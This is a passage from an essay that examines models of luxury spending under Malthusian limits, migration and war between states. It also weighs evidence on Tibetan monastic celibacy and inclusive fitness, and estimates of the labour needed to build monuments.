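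It also falls on the generations alive during the change, who at first eat about 11 per cent less because a ninth of the land and labour that grew food now makes flowers. With the value of δ that Wu uses in his simulations, half of the fall in population takes about 70 years. With the weaker response that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated for England, it would take between 160 and 320 years. Several generations could therefore go a little hungry before their descendants ate as well as people did before the change and owned more.

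Wu incorrectly writes that *U* in the equilibrium formula rises with β. In this example it falls, from 0.80 to 0.76 times *x̄*. The two values are on different scales, because changing β changes how the formula weighs food against luxury. People are about 8 per cent better off by the old taste and about 18 per cent better off by the new one. The theorem is sound, but it is safer to compare the food and luxury that people have than to compare values of *U*.

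The budget claim, that the poor have nothing to spare for art or gods, fails in this model. People with only enough food to keep their numbers constant can devote half of their land and labour to flowers forever. But this result depends partly on the utility function, under which a starving person spends the same share of income on flowers as a rich one. *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (2021) assumes that households buy manufactured goods only once their income is high enough, which happens when the population is small. Below that level, they spend extra income on raising more children, so the budget claim holds, again by assumption. Choosing between the two models for a poor village would require evidence of what it did with its spare grain.

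### Migrants and the limit on luxury

Wu thinks his first model is incomplete. In the model, if luxury technology improves even slightly faster than food technology, living standards rise steadily, at β times the difference between the two rates. He expects craftsmen to have improved faster than farmers because they could divide their work more finely, keep their methods secret, and depend less on nature. Yet he accepts the common view that ordinary people were hardly richer in 1800 than in remote antiquity. Food output had grown along with population, which rose from several million at the start of farming to almost a billion. Luxury output must therefore have grown in nearly the same proportion over that period, and he thinks the match is too close to be chance.

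His explanation is migration. He considers many identical villages whose people can move freely but cannot trade. If one village finds a better way to grow flowers, people move in until life there is no better than elsewhere. By then the village has more flowers and less bread per head than its neighbours, so deaths exceed births, and newcomers keep filling the gap. They bring their own ways of gardening, which partly displace the better one. The same thing happens if the village has a fashion for flowers, since the newcomers come from places where girls ask their suitors for fewer. Villages with more bread per head have more births than deaths, and their emigrants spread their techniques and tastes.

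In the equations, a flower village's advantage over its neighbours stops growing once the gap in ln(*B*/*A*) reaches √(*g*/βδ), where *g* is the rate at which flower technique would improve if nobody moved. If β is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and *g* is 0.1 per cent a year, the village's *B*/*A* ends up only about 15 per cent higher than its neighbours'. Its people have 7 per cent less bread and 7 per cent more flowers than their neighbours, and newcomers equal to 0.7 per cent of its population arrive each year.

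Towns in pre-industrial Europe worked somewhat like this. Wu cites the historian Jan de Vries's figures for northern Europe between 1600 and 1650, when urban deaths exceeded births by 0.33 per cent a year but towns still grew by 0.32 per cent a year, so they must have taken in about 0.65 per cent a year from the countryside. The figures support the direction of movement, but townspeople may have died mainly of infections that spread in crowds, and the figures don't show whether migrants made the towns more like the villages they had left.

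For two villages that affect each other, with random ups and downs in luxury technique, Wu derives a threshold. Living standards grow in the long run only if

*g* > (*k*/2)(βδ)^(1/3)(σ²)^(2/3)

Here *g* is how much faster luxury technique would grow than food technique each year without migration, σ is the typical size of a year's random changes, and *k* is a constant of about 0.78. If β is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and σ is 0.02, the threshold is, by coincidence, 0.78 per thousand a year. He estimates that food technique improved by about 0.5 per thousand a year before the Industrial Revolution. On these numbers, luxury technique could have improved two and a half times as fast as food technique without making people better off in the long run.

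The value of δ in this calculation is far too high. It implies that doubling food per head would add about 7 percentage points a year to population growth, more than ten times the response that Bouscasse and colleagues found in England. With their estimates, the threshold drops to about 0.3 per thousand. The drop is small because the threshold depends on the cube root of δ. Wu explains that when population growth responds weakly to food, villages drift further apart, so the reward for moving grows and those who move bring ways of life that differ more from their hosts'. The lower threshold still weakens the argument, because luxury could then grow even if craftsmen improved only moderately faster than farmers.

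### A hundred simulated regions

Wu then simulated a hundred regions on a ten-by-ten grid, in steps of a decade. Food technique tended to improve by 0.5 per cent a decade and luxury technique by 1 per cent, each with random changes of about 5 per cent. Migration was slow. In a typical year, about 1 per cent of a region's people moved to a neighbouring region that was twice as well off.

Average satisfaction rose about tenfold in ten thousand years without migration, and just as much when people moved but took no techniques with them. When they carried their techniques, satisfaction showed no upward trend. Regions still had cycles of good and bad times lasting thousands of years, but the best-off region was never more than twice as well off as the worst. Techniques improved faster with migration than without it, and the total population grew more. A tenth as much migration was still enough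 to stop the rise in satisfaction. The result also held on grids from three to twenty regions wide.

It depends much more on what happens when migrants know less than their hosts. In the main simulation, their techniques replace better ones, which might describe an invasion. Wu also ran a peaceful version in which people copy only superior techniques. Living standards rose slowly and levelled off at a higher point after about 20,000 years, roughly twice as long as farming has existed. Under this version's assumptions, if newcomers had always learned from their hosts, people would still have been getting richer when the Industrial Revolution began. Stagnation over historical time therefore requires a good deal of destruction, or larger random changes in technique than Wu assumed.

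Luxury stays low but positive in Wu's simulation because he built that result in. In the two-village equations, luxury shrinks towards zero whenever migration dominates. To avoid this, he made luxury technique improve much faster whenever it fell behind food technique, reasoning that people want luxuries badly when they are rare. The simulation therefore can't be used to estimate how much luxury a Malthusian society would keep.

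The simulation also holds tastes constant. People in every region and century devote half of their land and labour to luxury, so their taste for it never weakens, though their skill in producing it stops growing. Wu says that the argument extends easily to tastes, but that holds only if migrants keep the tastes of the places they left. He grants in a footnote that they may adopt some of their hosts' culture, which would slow the dilution. If they adopt all of it, a luxury-loving region can maintain its taste for luxury by attracting migrants, much as London maintained its population.

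The economist Jeffrey Ely reached the opposite conclusion about migration. In his theory, as summarised in *Anti-Malthus* (Levine and Modica, 2013), people move to places with more efficient institutions, and those institutions spread over time. Ely's migrants adopt the ways of the place they choose, whereas Wu's replace them with their own. Some of the historical cases in the 2015 paper fit Ely's theory better. For instance, scholars who fled Constantinople in the fifteenth century revived Greek studies in Italy, which is good evidence that ideas travelled with people, although the studies they brought were a luxury that did not help produce food.

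Wu concedes that his theory is in one sense a tautology and regards this as a strength. By definition, people enjoy a luxury at the expense of their group's fitness, so competition between groups must hold it back. Whether a given temple or festival was a luxury is still a factual question. A festival that helped to recruit allies, for example, would count as a subsistence good.

### Did living standards stand still?

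*Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018), which Wu co-wrote, starts from the same two goods but disputes the long stagnation that he set out to explain. It places a Malthusian limit on food and none on the second good, which improves people's lives without affecting population growth. The paper argues that living standards before the Industrial Revolution varied much more across time and place than economists used to believe, and that models built to produce long stagnation are explaining something doubtful. The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014), calls the second good circuses and gives it no effect on survival. Food is the only good that both models predict will stay flat, and according to the abstract, the belief in flat living standards rests largely on measures of food production.

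Luxury per head can rise even if luxury technique improves more slowly than food technique. Farming needs a great deal of land and most crafts need little, so population growth reduces output per farmer more than output per potter. If γ is 0.5 in farming and 0.75 in the crafts, luxury per head rises as long as craft technique improves more than half as fast as farming technique. Wu assumes this effect away to keep his equations simple, adding that including it would make stagnation even harder to explain without migration. The effect is equally a reason to doubt that stagnation occurred.

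The two positions are closer than they look. Wu reports that he and his colleagues agreed that Europe did not recover its Roman income per head until perhaps the eve of the Industrial Revolution, which does not fit steady growth. Morris estimated that manufactured goods tripled, but this took 5,500 years, a growth rate of only 0.2 per thousand a year, or half a per cent in a generation. Nobody would have noticed such a trend in a lifetime, and a historian could call it either growth or stagnation.

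Wu suggests a way to reconcile the two papers. He distinguishes universal luxuries, which appeal to everyone, from provincial luxuries, which appeal only to people brought up in a particular culture. Outsiders don't migrate for provincial luxuries, such as shrines to gods they have never heard of, so migration holds back the growth of universal luxuries but not of provincial ones. He thinks this may be why pre-industrial cultures were diverse even though most people's lives were materially alike.

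### States that spend on swords

Wu's distinction protects local customs only from voluntary migrants, because a conqueror may want the land even if he doesn't value the shrine. Levine and Modica think that customs and institutions have spread mainly through invasion, along with missionaries and explorers, and that people have seldom moved "into the arms of welcoming neighbors". In their model, the inhabitants of each plot of land settle into a stable arrangement, in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Occasionally a shock or an outside power disrupts a plot, which then goes through a period of turmoil before settling into an arrangement again. Plots with compatible arrangements can form a larger society, and societies with more power are harder to disrupt.

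They prove that when the world has many plots and disruptions are rare, the kind of society that prevails most of the time is the strongest of those that try to expand and whose members have reason to obey the rules. Inward-looking societies do not last in the long run, however strong they are, because they never win back lost land.

Strength comes from free resources, meaning the output left over after subsistence, incentives to work and elite consumption. These are greatest in a society of intermediate size, which is neither the most populous nor the richest per head. In the country in the table, if output is measured in units of the food one person needs, 10,000 people produce 10,000 units and have nothing to spare. A hundred people produce 1,000 units and can spare 900. The surplus is largest with 2,500 people, who produce 5,000 units and can spare half of them.

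This row of the table also has the most total luxury. Wu's flower-lovers and the strongest state that Levine and Modica describe have the same population and the same surplus, and differ only in what they buy with it. Average income in such a country is twice subsistence. That is close to what Milanovic and colleagues estimated for the Roman Empire and medieval England, but the match proves little because the figure of two comes from setting γ at 0.5.

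A surplus of this kind lasts only if something keeps the population down. Levine and Modica's examples are rules that delay marriage until a couple has property, and harsh penalties for unmarried mothers. On their account, such rules make a society stronger, because farmers on the edge of starvation cannot leave their fields to fight, and a smaller, better-fed neighbouring society can take their land. A custom that lowers births could thus leave individual families with fewer descendants but help the society that imposes it. If this model is right, war can favour customs that differences in fertility select against, though Hanson counts both as direct selection.

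Levine and Modica also consider a society whose people can take their surplus as jewellery or swords. Everyone prefers jewellery, but neighbours armed with swords would soon defeat a society that chose it, so the society that survives in the long run is one whose members shun anyone who will not pay for swords. They remark that a monarchy which spends its profits on large and beautiful palaces "has less of a future". In a footnote they exempt jewellery that people can easily turn into swords in wartime, counting it as part of a state's power.

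The theorem concerns the share of time that the world spends under one kind of society, and does not specify how soon a weaker society will disappear. The rarer disruptions are, the longer a weaker society can survive before a run of bad luck removes it. The theory is therefore consistent with a kingdom that builds palaces for four hundred years and with one that its neighbours destroy in forty. Hanson's statement that maladapted peasant cultures were "quickly replaced" also requires a claim about how often disruptions occurred.

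*Conflict Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, also by Levine and Modica, examines what happens when outsiders have little influence. One state then tends to dominate, and in their example it has inefficiently high taxes, generously paid officials and a poor population. This resembles Hanson's later concession that selection was often weak inside large empires. The generous pay also lets officials buy luxuries.

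### Expectations for monuments, ritual and leisure

The models make different predictions about monuments. Wu lists them among the luxuries that Malthusian pressure does not suppress. A temple to a local god is a provincial luxury, so migration would not suppress it either, and he would expect such buildings to last, to vary greatly from place to place, and to reduce the population. He would expect a public bath or a well-built house, which anyone might envy, to stay scarce. Dutta and colleagues would expect building to increase as craftsmen improved. Levine and Modica's reasoning implies that building should shrink when dangerous rivals appear, unless the state could redirect the same labourers and grain to war. A king who can call up ten thousand men to haul stone can perhaps also call them up to fight, in which case his pyramid is evidence of unused military strength.

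Monuments may also have reduced the population by less than the estimates in the table. Wu assumes that making luxuries takes land and labour in the same proportions as growing food, but quarrying and hauling take hardly any farmland. With γ at 0.5, moving a tenth of all land and labour into luxury leaves the population 19 per cent smaller than if everyone grew food. Moving a tenth of the labour alone leaves it 10 per cent smaller, because the remaining farmers still use all the land. This assumes that building takes time away from farming. If the hauling is done in a season without farm work, the reduction is smaller still, apart from the effect of the extra food the haulers eat.

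Ritual combines subsistence and luxury. Villagers eat the ox they slaughter for a festival, so part of the expense is subsistence by Wu's definition, and only what they burn, bury, or eat when they are already full is a luxury. Like temples, rites appeal mainly to insiders, so migration should have little effect on them. Levine and Modica would count the expense against a society's strength, but their strongest society depends on members who notice and shun anyone who breaks its rules. They do not discuss festivals, but if villagers learned at a yearly festival who was still loyal, the festival might be worth more to the state than the grain it used up.

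Leisure is a luxury that everyone wants, so Wu's theory implies that competition should have eroded it. An easy-going district would attract people from harder-working ones until nobody there had much leisure. A one-tenth cut in working hours would lower the population by the same 10 per cent as a labour tax for building, if the lost hours were productive. Dutta and colleagues put no such limit on the good things in life other than food. Levine and Modica would ask whether people could use their free time to drill and fight. For farmers with an idle winter, that depends on whether their enemies also campaigned in winter.

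## Religious celibacy: family records and cross-cultural data

Lifelong celibacy leaves a person with no descendants, whereas the luxuries in the economists' models reduce the number of descendants indirectly, by using up land or labour. A monastery therefore lasts only through recruitment, and many recruits were children whose parents sent them. The question for Hanson's argument is whether parents who gave up a son ended up with fewer grandchildren than parents who kept all their sons. If they did not, celibacy left the monk without descendants but did not reduce the number of grandchildren his parents had.

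### Counting monks and counting celibates

The Conversation reported that historical accounts describe families in parts of Gansu, a Chinese province that reaches onto the Tibetan plateau, sending one boy in seven to a monastery, often at about the age of seven. In medieval Europe, probably no more than about 3 per cent of men had religious occupations.

Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026) give some higher figures in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices across different world religions*. Up to 40 per cent of men in early twentieth-century Mongolia became Buddhist monks, according to a survey Ivan Maiskii published in 1921. In Sama, a village in Nepal, 19 per cent of the female population were nuns. In a part of Ladakh, in India, as many as two-thirds of single men were monks, but that fraction excludes married men, so it can't be compared with the others.

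These figures count people who joined religious orders, some of whom had families. Mongolian monks often lived outside the monasteries, some with de facto wives, so the share of Mongolian men who stayed childless was probably well below 40 per cent. Thai men commonly take vows for a few months or years and then marry, so the 213,175 monks in an official count of 1976 must have included many future fathers.

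The Tibetan figures are probably closer to a count of lifelong celibates. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality*, report that monks make up about 15 per cent of the men in the part of Gansu they studied. Boys enter between the ages of seven and ten and live apart from the villages. Few leave, because former monks face strong public disapproval. Researchers still depend on what families tell them.

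### What a monk did for his brothers

The best family-level evidence comes from a 2017 survey of Amdo Tibetans in Gansu. Researchers interviewed the heads of 530 households in 21 villages, nearly nine-tenths of all households there. The families keep yaks and sheep and grow crops. Property passes mainly from father to son, and a bride usually moves in with her husband's family. The households reported 268 living monks and five nuns. The monks made up 14 per cent of the 1,889 living men and boys, which matches the one in seven reported in the older accounts.

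*Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022) uses the survey to compare families with and without monks. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen, and about as many as men with no brothers. Women with a monk brother had no more children than women with lay brothers. Men who had sent a son to the monastery had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers, even though that son was celibate.

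The likely reason is inheritance. Monks inherit nothing from their parents, so a couple with two sons can leave their herd and land to one if the other becomes a monk. Using the same survey, Zhou, Ge, Micheletti and colleagues (2022, *Monks relax sibling competition over parental resources in Tibetan populations*) found that boys with an older brother were more likely to become monks, that first-born sons usually took over the parents' household, and that men with a monk brother were wealthier than men with only lay brothers. Daughters did not compete for the household, which would explain why monks' sisters gained nothing.

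Tibetan parents give other reasons for sending a son to a monastery. Some want religious merit, some have a son who is drawn to monks, and some act on a lama's advice that a sick boy should enter the monastery if he recovers. Others are too poor to support another child or don't want to split a herd. A father who acts purely for merit still leaves the herd undivided, so the custom could help his family whatever his motive.

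A monk might also help his family by bringing home the payments he receives for performing rituals and any gifts of food and money. But a man with a monk brother had no more children than an only son, so Micheletti and colleagues infer that this kind of help was unimportant or absent.

### Whether the gain covered the loss

Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023) dispute almost every step of this argument in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*. They first point out that one brother with 1.75 times the usual number of children has fewer than two brothers with the usual number each. At that rate, a monk gives his parents more grandchildren only if they have at least three sons. With three, the two lay brothers have 3.5 times the usual number between them, compared with 3 times if all three had stayed laymen. Few families in the area had three sons, because the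 government had limited them to three children since the late 1980s.

In a reply, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) point out that brothers do not have equal numbers of children. Among laymen with a brother, first-borns had 1.08 children on average and younger brothers 0.45, so a pair had about 1.53. Among first-born men with exactly one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as those whose brother was a layman.

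Together, these figures imply about 1.72 children for the single heir against 1.53 for two lay brothers, a gain of 12 per cent. This gain is fragile because younger brothers had had less time to start families. The men were born between 1961 and 2000, so the youngest were about 17 at the time of the survey. If the younger brothers each had 0.2 more children and everyone else had no more, the advantage would disappear.

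The Queensland group's other main objection concerns the grandfathers. A first-born son rarely becomes a monk, so a man with only one son would hardly ever have sent him to a monastery. Yet the comparison group included such men. A change of wording in the correction to the 2022 paper (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2023) makes clear that the group consisted of all fathers without monk sons, even those who had only daughters. The critics asked for the same test on fathers of at least two sons, and the reply includes it.

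| Comparison | Ratio of children or grandchildren | 95% range | People compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a monk brother against men with lay brothers | 1.75 | 1.39–2.20 | 934 (including only sons) |
| The same, first-born men with one younger brother | 1.59 | 1.12–2.27 | 134 |
| Fathers of monks against other men with a child | 1.15 | 1.04–1.27 | 2,269 |
| The same, men with at least one son | 1.16 | 1.01–1.33 | 1,195 |
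| The same, men with at least two sons | 1.14 | 0.86–1.51 | 236 |

The last row is the fairest comparison but the least certain. The estimate hardly changes, but with so few men the range runs from 14 per cent fewer grandchildren to 51 per cent more. A loss of 14 per cent in each generation would be very large compared with the 5 per cent or so that an English household might have lost to a burdensome custom. Micheletti and colleagues conclude that having a monk son "does not appear to be a cost". The data are consistent with that, but also with a sizeable loss of grandchildren.

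They also argue that their account doesn't require a gain. If parents send sons to the monastery until there is nothing more to gain, then in a settled population fathers of monks will have as many grandchildren as other fathers. They think these villages may be in that state, because parents quickly resumed the custom once the monasteries reopened. The reasoning is sound, but it means that only a clear loss would count against their account.

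The wives of monks' brothers also had their first child at an estimated average age of 20.9, against 23.4 for other women, and had 1.24 times as many children, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. It covers 929 women, the same number the reply gives for all women born in those decades, so the other women may include unmarried ones. If so, part of the difference is between wives and single women.

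Some of the critics' smaller complaints seem to have answers. They noticed that 31 men without brothers were missing from the analysis of first-borns. According to the correction, this analysis covered first-born children, not first-born sons, so it would exclude a man with an older sister. But outsiders can't rerun the main tests, because Micheletti and colleagues withheld some of the variables. Publishing them all would have made 43 per cent of the grandfathers identifiable.

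Boys did not become monks at random, so families that sent a son may have differed from the start. The researchers controlled for wealth using the number of yaks each household owned in 2017, decades after many of the decisions. This matters less for men who grew up soon after 1981, when the government distributed livestock by household size. Monasteries were closed from 1958 until about 1980, so many of the older fathers could not have sent a boy at the usual age. The records include dead people only if they have living descendants, so they would miss a family that relied on one heir to continue the line and then lost him.

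The villages were also no longer Malthusian by 2017. People had wages and state benefits, and the birth limit capped how many children an heir could have, even with an undivided herd. A few generations earlier, an heir with the same herd might have raised eight children, or lost most of them in one bad winter. The survey is therefore better evidence that brothers gained than of how much they would have gained near subsistence.

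Older relatives may have benefited too. Zhou and colleagues followed 713 people aged 50 and over for about seven years, during which 54 died. After adjusting for age, sex, herd size and other differences, they estimated that the death rate in households with a monk was 0.31 times the rate in other households (range 0.14 to 0.67). Grandparents in the area look after small children, so longer lives could mean more surviving grandchildren.

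The death counts deserve some caution, though, because the 713 people appear to include 47 monks whose survival the researchers did not track. Leaving the monks out raises the share of people who died in monks' households from 4.2 to about 5 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent in other households. The researchers also had no record of people's health at the start, so the gap may exist because healthier families were better able to spare a son.

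### When parents should want a monk

Micheletti and colleagues modelled mathematically when selection would favour sending a son away. In the model, people live in many separate districts, and each woman has a large number of sons and daughters. A boy becomes celibate with probability *x*, which is also the share of monks among men. Each of the other young men moves to another district with probability *d*, and all of them then compete for a fixed number of places in which a man can marry and have children. This assumption suits a Malthusian district, where the number of farms is limited.

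Suppose first that a monk does nothing except abstain. He gives up his chance of a place, a loss of

*c* = 1/(1 − *x*)

which grows as monks become more common, since each remaining competitor has a better chance. Another man takes the place. This helps the monk's kin only if the monk would have stayed in the district, the other man also stayed, and the two are related. If *r* is the average relatedness between boys born in the district, the gain is *c*(1 − *d*)²*r*. Neither (1 − *d*) nor *r* can exceed 1, so the gain can't exceed the loss. The same holds when parents decide, because most of the freed places go to other people's sons. Selection never favours abstaining alone, which rules out the idea that monks evolved to keep the population down for everyone's good.

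Now suppose that a monk also makes his brothers more competitive, for instance by leaving them his share of the herd. Let *t* be a man's competitiveness, which rises with the share of his brothers who are monks, and let *b* be the proportional rise in *t* from a small increase in that share. Selection on parents then favours sending a son when

(*b* − *c*)(*R*₁ − (1 − *d*)²*R*₂) > 0

Here *R*₁ is a parent's relatedness to a son and *R*₂ is a parent's relatedness to the average boy in the district. Parents are more closely related to their own sons, so the second bracket is positive and the condition reduces to *b* > *c*. Equivalently, parents do best by maximising (1 − *x*) × *t*, the number of lay sons multiplied by how well each one does.

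The boy's interests differ from his parents', because he is more closely related to himself than to his brothers. If all young men leave the district before marrying, he does best to become a monk only if *b* is more than twice *c*, since full brothers share half their genes. Parents therefore always favour more monks than the boys would choose. Von Pein and colleagues rightly stress that the condition is *b* > *c*, and that evidence of some benefit to brothers is not enough to show that it holds.

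For a numerical example, let competitiveness be *t* = 1 + η√*x*, which appears to be the curve in Micheletti and colleagues' illustrations. Here η measures how much monks help their brothers, so a man whose brothers were all monks would be 1 + η times as competitive as a man with no monk brothers. Setting *b* equal to *c* gives the stable share of monks.

| η | Share of monks if parents decide | Share if boys decide (full brothers, all men move away) |
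|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | 19% | 8% |
| 5 | 26% | 14% |
| no limit | 33% | 20% |

When parents decide, a share of one in seven requires η to be about 1.3. The survey suggests less help than that. If the ratio of 1.59 describes a man with half to all of his brothers in the monastery, η is between about 0.6 and 0.8, and the stable share is between 6 and 9 per cent. The larger ratio of 1.75 gives 8 to 12 per cent. So the villages had somewhat more monks than parents' interests can explain on this curve, though the margins of error are wide enough to account for the difference.

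No value of η gives the Mongolian figure of 40 per cent. This limit comes from assuming that competitiveness rises with the square root of the share of brothers who are monks. If it rose linearly instead, parents could favour 40 per cent, but only if a man with 40 per cent of his brothers in the monastery were three times as competitive as a man with none. It seems more plausible that many of Mongolia's monks had children, or that the monasteries filled for reasons other than the family's interest.

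Von Pein and colleagues also object that the model treats the custom as if parents passed it on genetically, whereas people learn customs from many sources. Micheletti and colleagues answer that they use the model only to identify what is in a family's interest. They assume that parents recognize this and act on it, but that assumption needs separate evidence.

### Monks and nuns in 352 societies

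If rivalry over property drives celibacy, it should be more common where brothers or sisters have more to compete for. Šaffa and colleagues tested this using a library of ethnographic reports. They found some form of lifelong religious celibacy in 51 of 352 societies, and analysed the 333 with complete records. They expected celibacy to be more common where land passes down in families, where marriage requires large payments, and where men have one wife. They also expected monks where the groom's family pays and nuns where the bride's family pays. Their statistical models account for the fact that societies with related languages often share inherited customs.

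The results generally point in the expected direction, but most of the ranges are also consistent with no effect. The table gives the results as odds ratios, so a ratio of 2 means the odds of celibacy are twice as high where the condition holds.

| Condition | Outcome | Odds ratio (approx.) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men commonly have several wives | Any celibacy | 0.3 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Families inherit land | Any celibacy | 1.6 | 0.9–2.9 |
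| Large payments at marriage | Any celibacy | 1.2 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Groom's family pays | Monks | 1.9 | 0.9–3.8 |
| Sons inherit | Monks | 1.8 | 0.8–3.9 |
| Bride's family pays | Nuns | 1.4 | 0.7–2.7 |

Only the first result is clear, and religion may explain much of it. Christianity forbids a man to have several wives and also provides monasteries, so monogamy and religious celibacy would occur together even if dowries had no influence on parents' decisions. Within each religion, Šaffa and colleagues found that the effects of marriage form were weak and uncertain. Religion accounted for about twice as much of the variation in celibacy as shared linguistic descent did, and most of the pattern came from Buddhist and Christian societies.

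The very small *p*-values from simulated Buddhist and Christian societies add little, because simulating more societies can make almost any difference statistically significant. The test of monks against nuns is weaker still. It covers 44 societies, and 21 of the societies with celibacy had both monks and nuns, so they count as a yes for both sexes regardless of who paid for the wedding.

Some individual cases fit the theory. In South Korea's Chungcheong province, where daughters received large dowries, nunneries outnumbered monasteries three to one. In Thailand, fewer men became monks in the 1960s, as schools and new jobs made sons less dependent on their parents' property.

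The exceptions need separate explanations. Many African societies have bride payments but no monks, which Šaffa and colleagues attribute to plentiful land and herds that grow back. Hindu families paid very heavy dowries but had no convents, perhaps because large dowries are fairly recent, or because some families killed infant daughters. These explanations are plausible, but Šaffa and colleagues offered them after seeing which societies did not fit. The Inca state kept chosen women celibate on pain of death and had no equivalent institution for men. There the ruler, not the parents, seems to have imposed celibacy.

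Šaffa and colleagues assume there were no celibates where ethnographers mention none, although they warn that a lack of reports does not prove this. Monasteries are hard to overlook, so the assumption probably introduces little error.

### Noble houses and Irish farms

European records go back further than the Tibetan ones, to societies that were certainly Malthusian. In a 1986 study of Portuguese noble genealogies, James Boone found that families of higher rank directed more of their children into religious careers. Elizabeth Hill's 1999 comparison of two French noble families suggested that lines with more celibates were more likely to last. In 2006, Deady and colleagues found from nineteenth-century Irish census returns that families who sent a son to train as a priest were larger, richer and more likely to own land than others.

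Micheletti and colleagues note that none of these studies shows that the celibates' parents or siblings had more descendants. Two French families are too few to establish a pattern. The Irish result could just mean that richer families could afford to send a son to seminary. A family with six sons also has more chances to produce a priest than a family with two, so the link between priests and family size needs no evolutionary explanation. Catholic priests in the United States today also come from larger families, but poorer ones.

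Noble families may also have cared more about keeping their estates whole than about leaving many descendants. A family that married off one son and placed the others in the Church avoided dividing its property, but it depended on that one marriage for heirs. De la Croix and colleagues found that the English gentry stayed single or childless more often than their poorer neighbours. The gentry may have been protecting the family name and property, even if that meant fewer descendants. Convents served a similar purpose for daughters. In the late medieval and early modern periods, elites competed to marry their daughters upwards, which drove up dowries, and many upper-class girls entered convents.

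These families lived far above subsistence, so their choices are weak evidence of whether poor families could do the same. The Gansu villagers are better evidence, since ordinary herding families there sent sons to monasteries.

### Recruiters and believers

The anthropologist Hector Qirko argued in 2002 that celibacy lasts because religious orders reinforce it psychologically and deter members from leaving by ostracizing those who do. Orders take recruits young, separate them from their relatives, dress them alike and give them new "brothers" and "fathers". Such methods could keep a boy to a vow he would not have chosen for himself.

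In Gansu this account works alongside the family one, since parents hand the boys over and the monastery keeps them. An abbot who wanted only numbers would take heirs as readily as younger sons, but first-born sons in Gansu seldom became monks. Monks also stayed in touch with their families, and both facts favour the family account. Control by the orders could still explain why there might be more monks than parents' interests account for, perhaps in Gansu and more plainly in Mongolia.

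Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how culture evolves, offered a different explanation in 2009. People have reason to doubt a preacher who gives up nothing for his beliefs. A celibate priest has given up something that an impostor would want to keep, so others are more likely to believe him, and his religion spreads together with its rules about cooperation. Communities with such a religion may then outgrow others or win converts from them. This selection between groups could make celibacy adaptive for a community even if it left every monk's family with fewer descendants.

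The Gansu survey can't test Henrich's idea. If monks strengthened the faith of a whole village, their neighbours would share the benefit, and comparing families within the village would not reveal it. The model doesn't rule the idea out either, because its result that abstaining is never advantageous concerns places freed within a district, and it leaves out conversion and conquest. A proper test would compare the growth of communities with celibate clergy to that of similar communities without them.

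There is one hint that celibates helped people outside their families. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Berman, Iannaccone and Ragusa in which the falling number of Catholic nuns strongly predicted changes in fertility across Europe. The study uses the number of nuns as a measure of the services they provided. If those services made it easier for other women to raise children, lay families made up for some of the births that nuns gave up. But the study covers a recent and wealthy Europe, and Catholic belief weakened in many other ways over the same decades.

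The decline of monasticism is consistent with all three accounts, so it doesn't show which is right. Micheletti and colleagues expect the custom to fade in Gansu as jobs in nearby towns make brothers less dependent on the herd. But a young man with wages can also defy his father and the abbot, and he may care less for the monks' example.

### Who fed the monks

A custom that does not harm parents can still harm their village. If one man in seven is a monk, about 7 per cent of the population eats without farming. With the same diminishing returns as in the earlier example of labour moved into luxury production, a society that takes 7 per cent of its workers off the land ends up with about 7 per cent fewer people. This is an upper limit, since monks perform services that people pay for, and some do ordinary work.

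Celibacy among monks need not reduce births. The Gansu survey counted 1,702 living women and girls and, excluding monks, 1,621 men and boys, so the monasteries left few women without husbands. However, births can fall when women become nuns. If a fifth of the women in a village never have children, as in Sama, the village has about a fifth fewer births unless the other women have more.

Monasteries could also weaken a society in war. Unless the monks fought, a neighbouring people of the same size without monasteries could call on a sixth more men. This disadvantage falls on the whole society, whether or not parents gained by sending a son, and matters only when an enemy attacks.

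## Monuments: what archaeology shows about their cost

Building a monument takes people away from farming for a season or a generation, whereas a monastery takes men off the land for life. Archaeologists can still measure a monument and use its size to estimate roughly how many days people spent building it. Comparing those days with the society's total labour shows how much food its people could have grown instead.

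### From volume to person-days

Archaeologists use a method called architectural energetics to estimate the labour needed to build a monument. They measure the volume of earth or stone, divide the building work into tasks such as digging, carrying and setting, and multiply the volume handled in each task by the time one person needs per cubic metre. The times come from experiments with replica tools, observations of people who still work by hand, and old building manuals.

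*Comparative labour rates in cross-cultural contexts* (Turner 2018) collects 25 published rates for digging soil, which range from about nine hours per cubic metre with a short stone hoe to half an hour with modern tools. Even in one series of experiments with replicas of the same hoe, the time ranged from 2.7 to 8.9 hours, partly because some diggers were fitter than others.

Labour is easiest to estimate for simple structures. Around 1200 CE the people of Moundville, a town of about 3,000 in what is now Alabama, built a wooden palisade more than two kilometres long. By Turner's highest estimate, they dug 1,540 cubic metres of trench at 3.45 hours per cubic metre and cut, carried and set 15,400 posts at 1.6 hours each. That is about 30,000 hours, or 15 ten-hour days for 200 people. If half the town worked 2,000 hours each per year, the palisade took about 1 per cent of one year's labour.

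Most sites are less well preserved, so estimates of the work they took can vary widely. For the tenth-century earth bank around Dublin, Turner combined the smallest and largest plausible volumes with the fastest and slowest digging rates, and his highest total was 42 times his lowest. For the rampart that replaced it, the highest was 160 times the lowest. A comparison of the two is more reliable than either total, provided that both are calculated with the same rates. The rampart took about six times as much work as the bank.

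### The Great Pyramid

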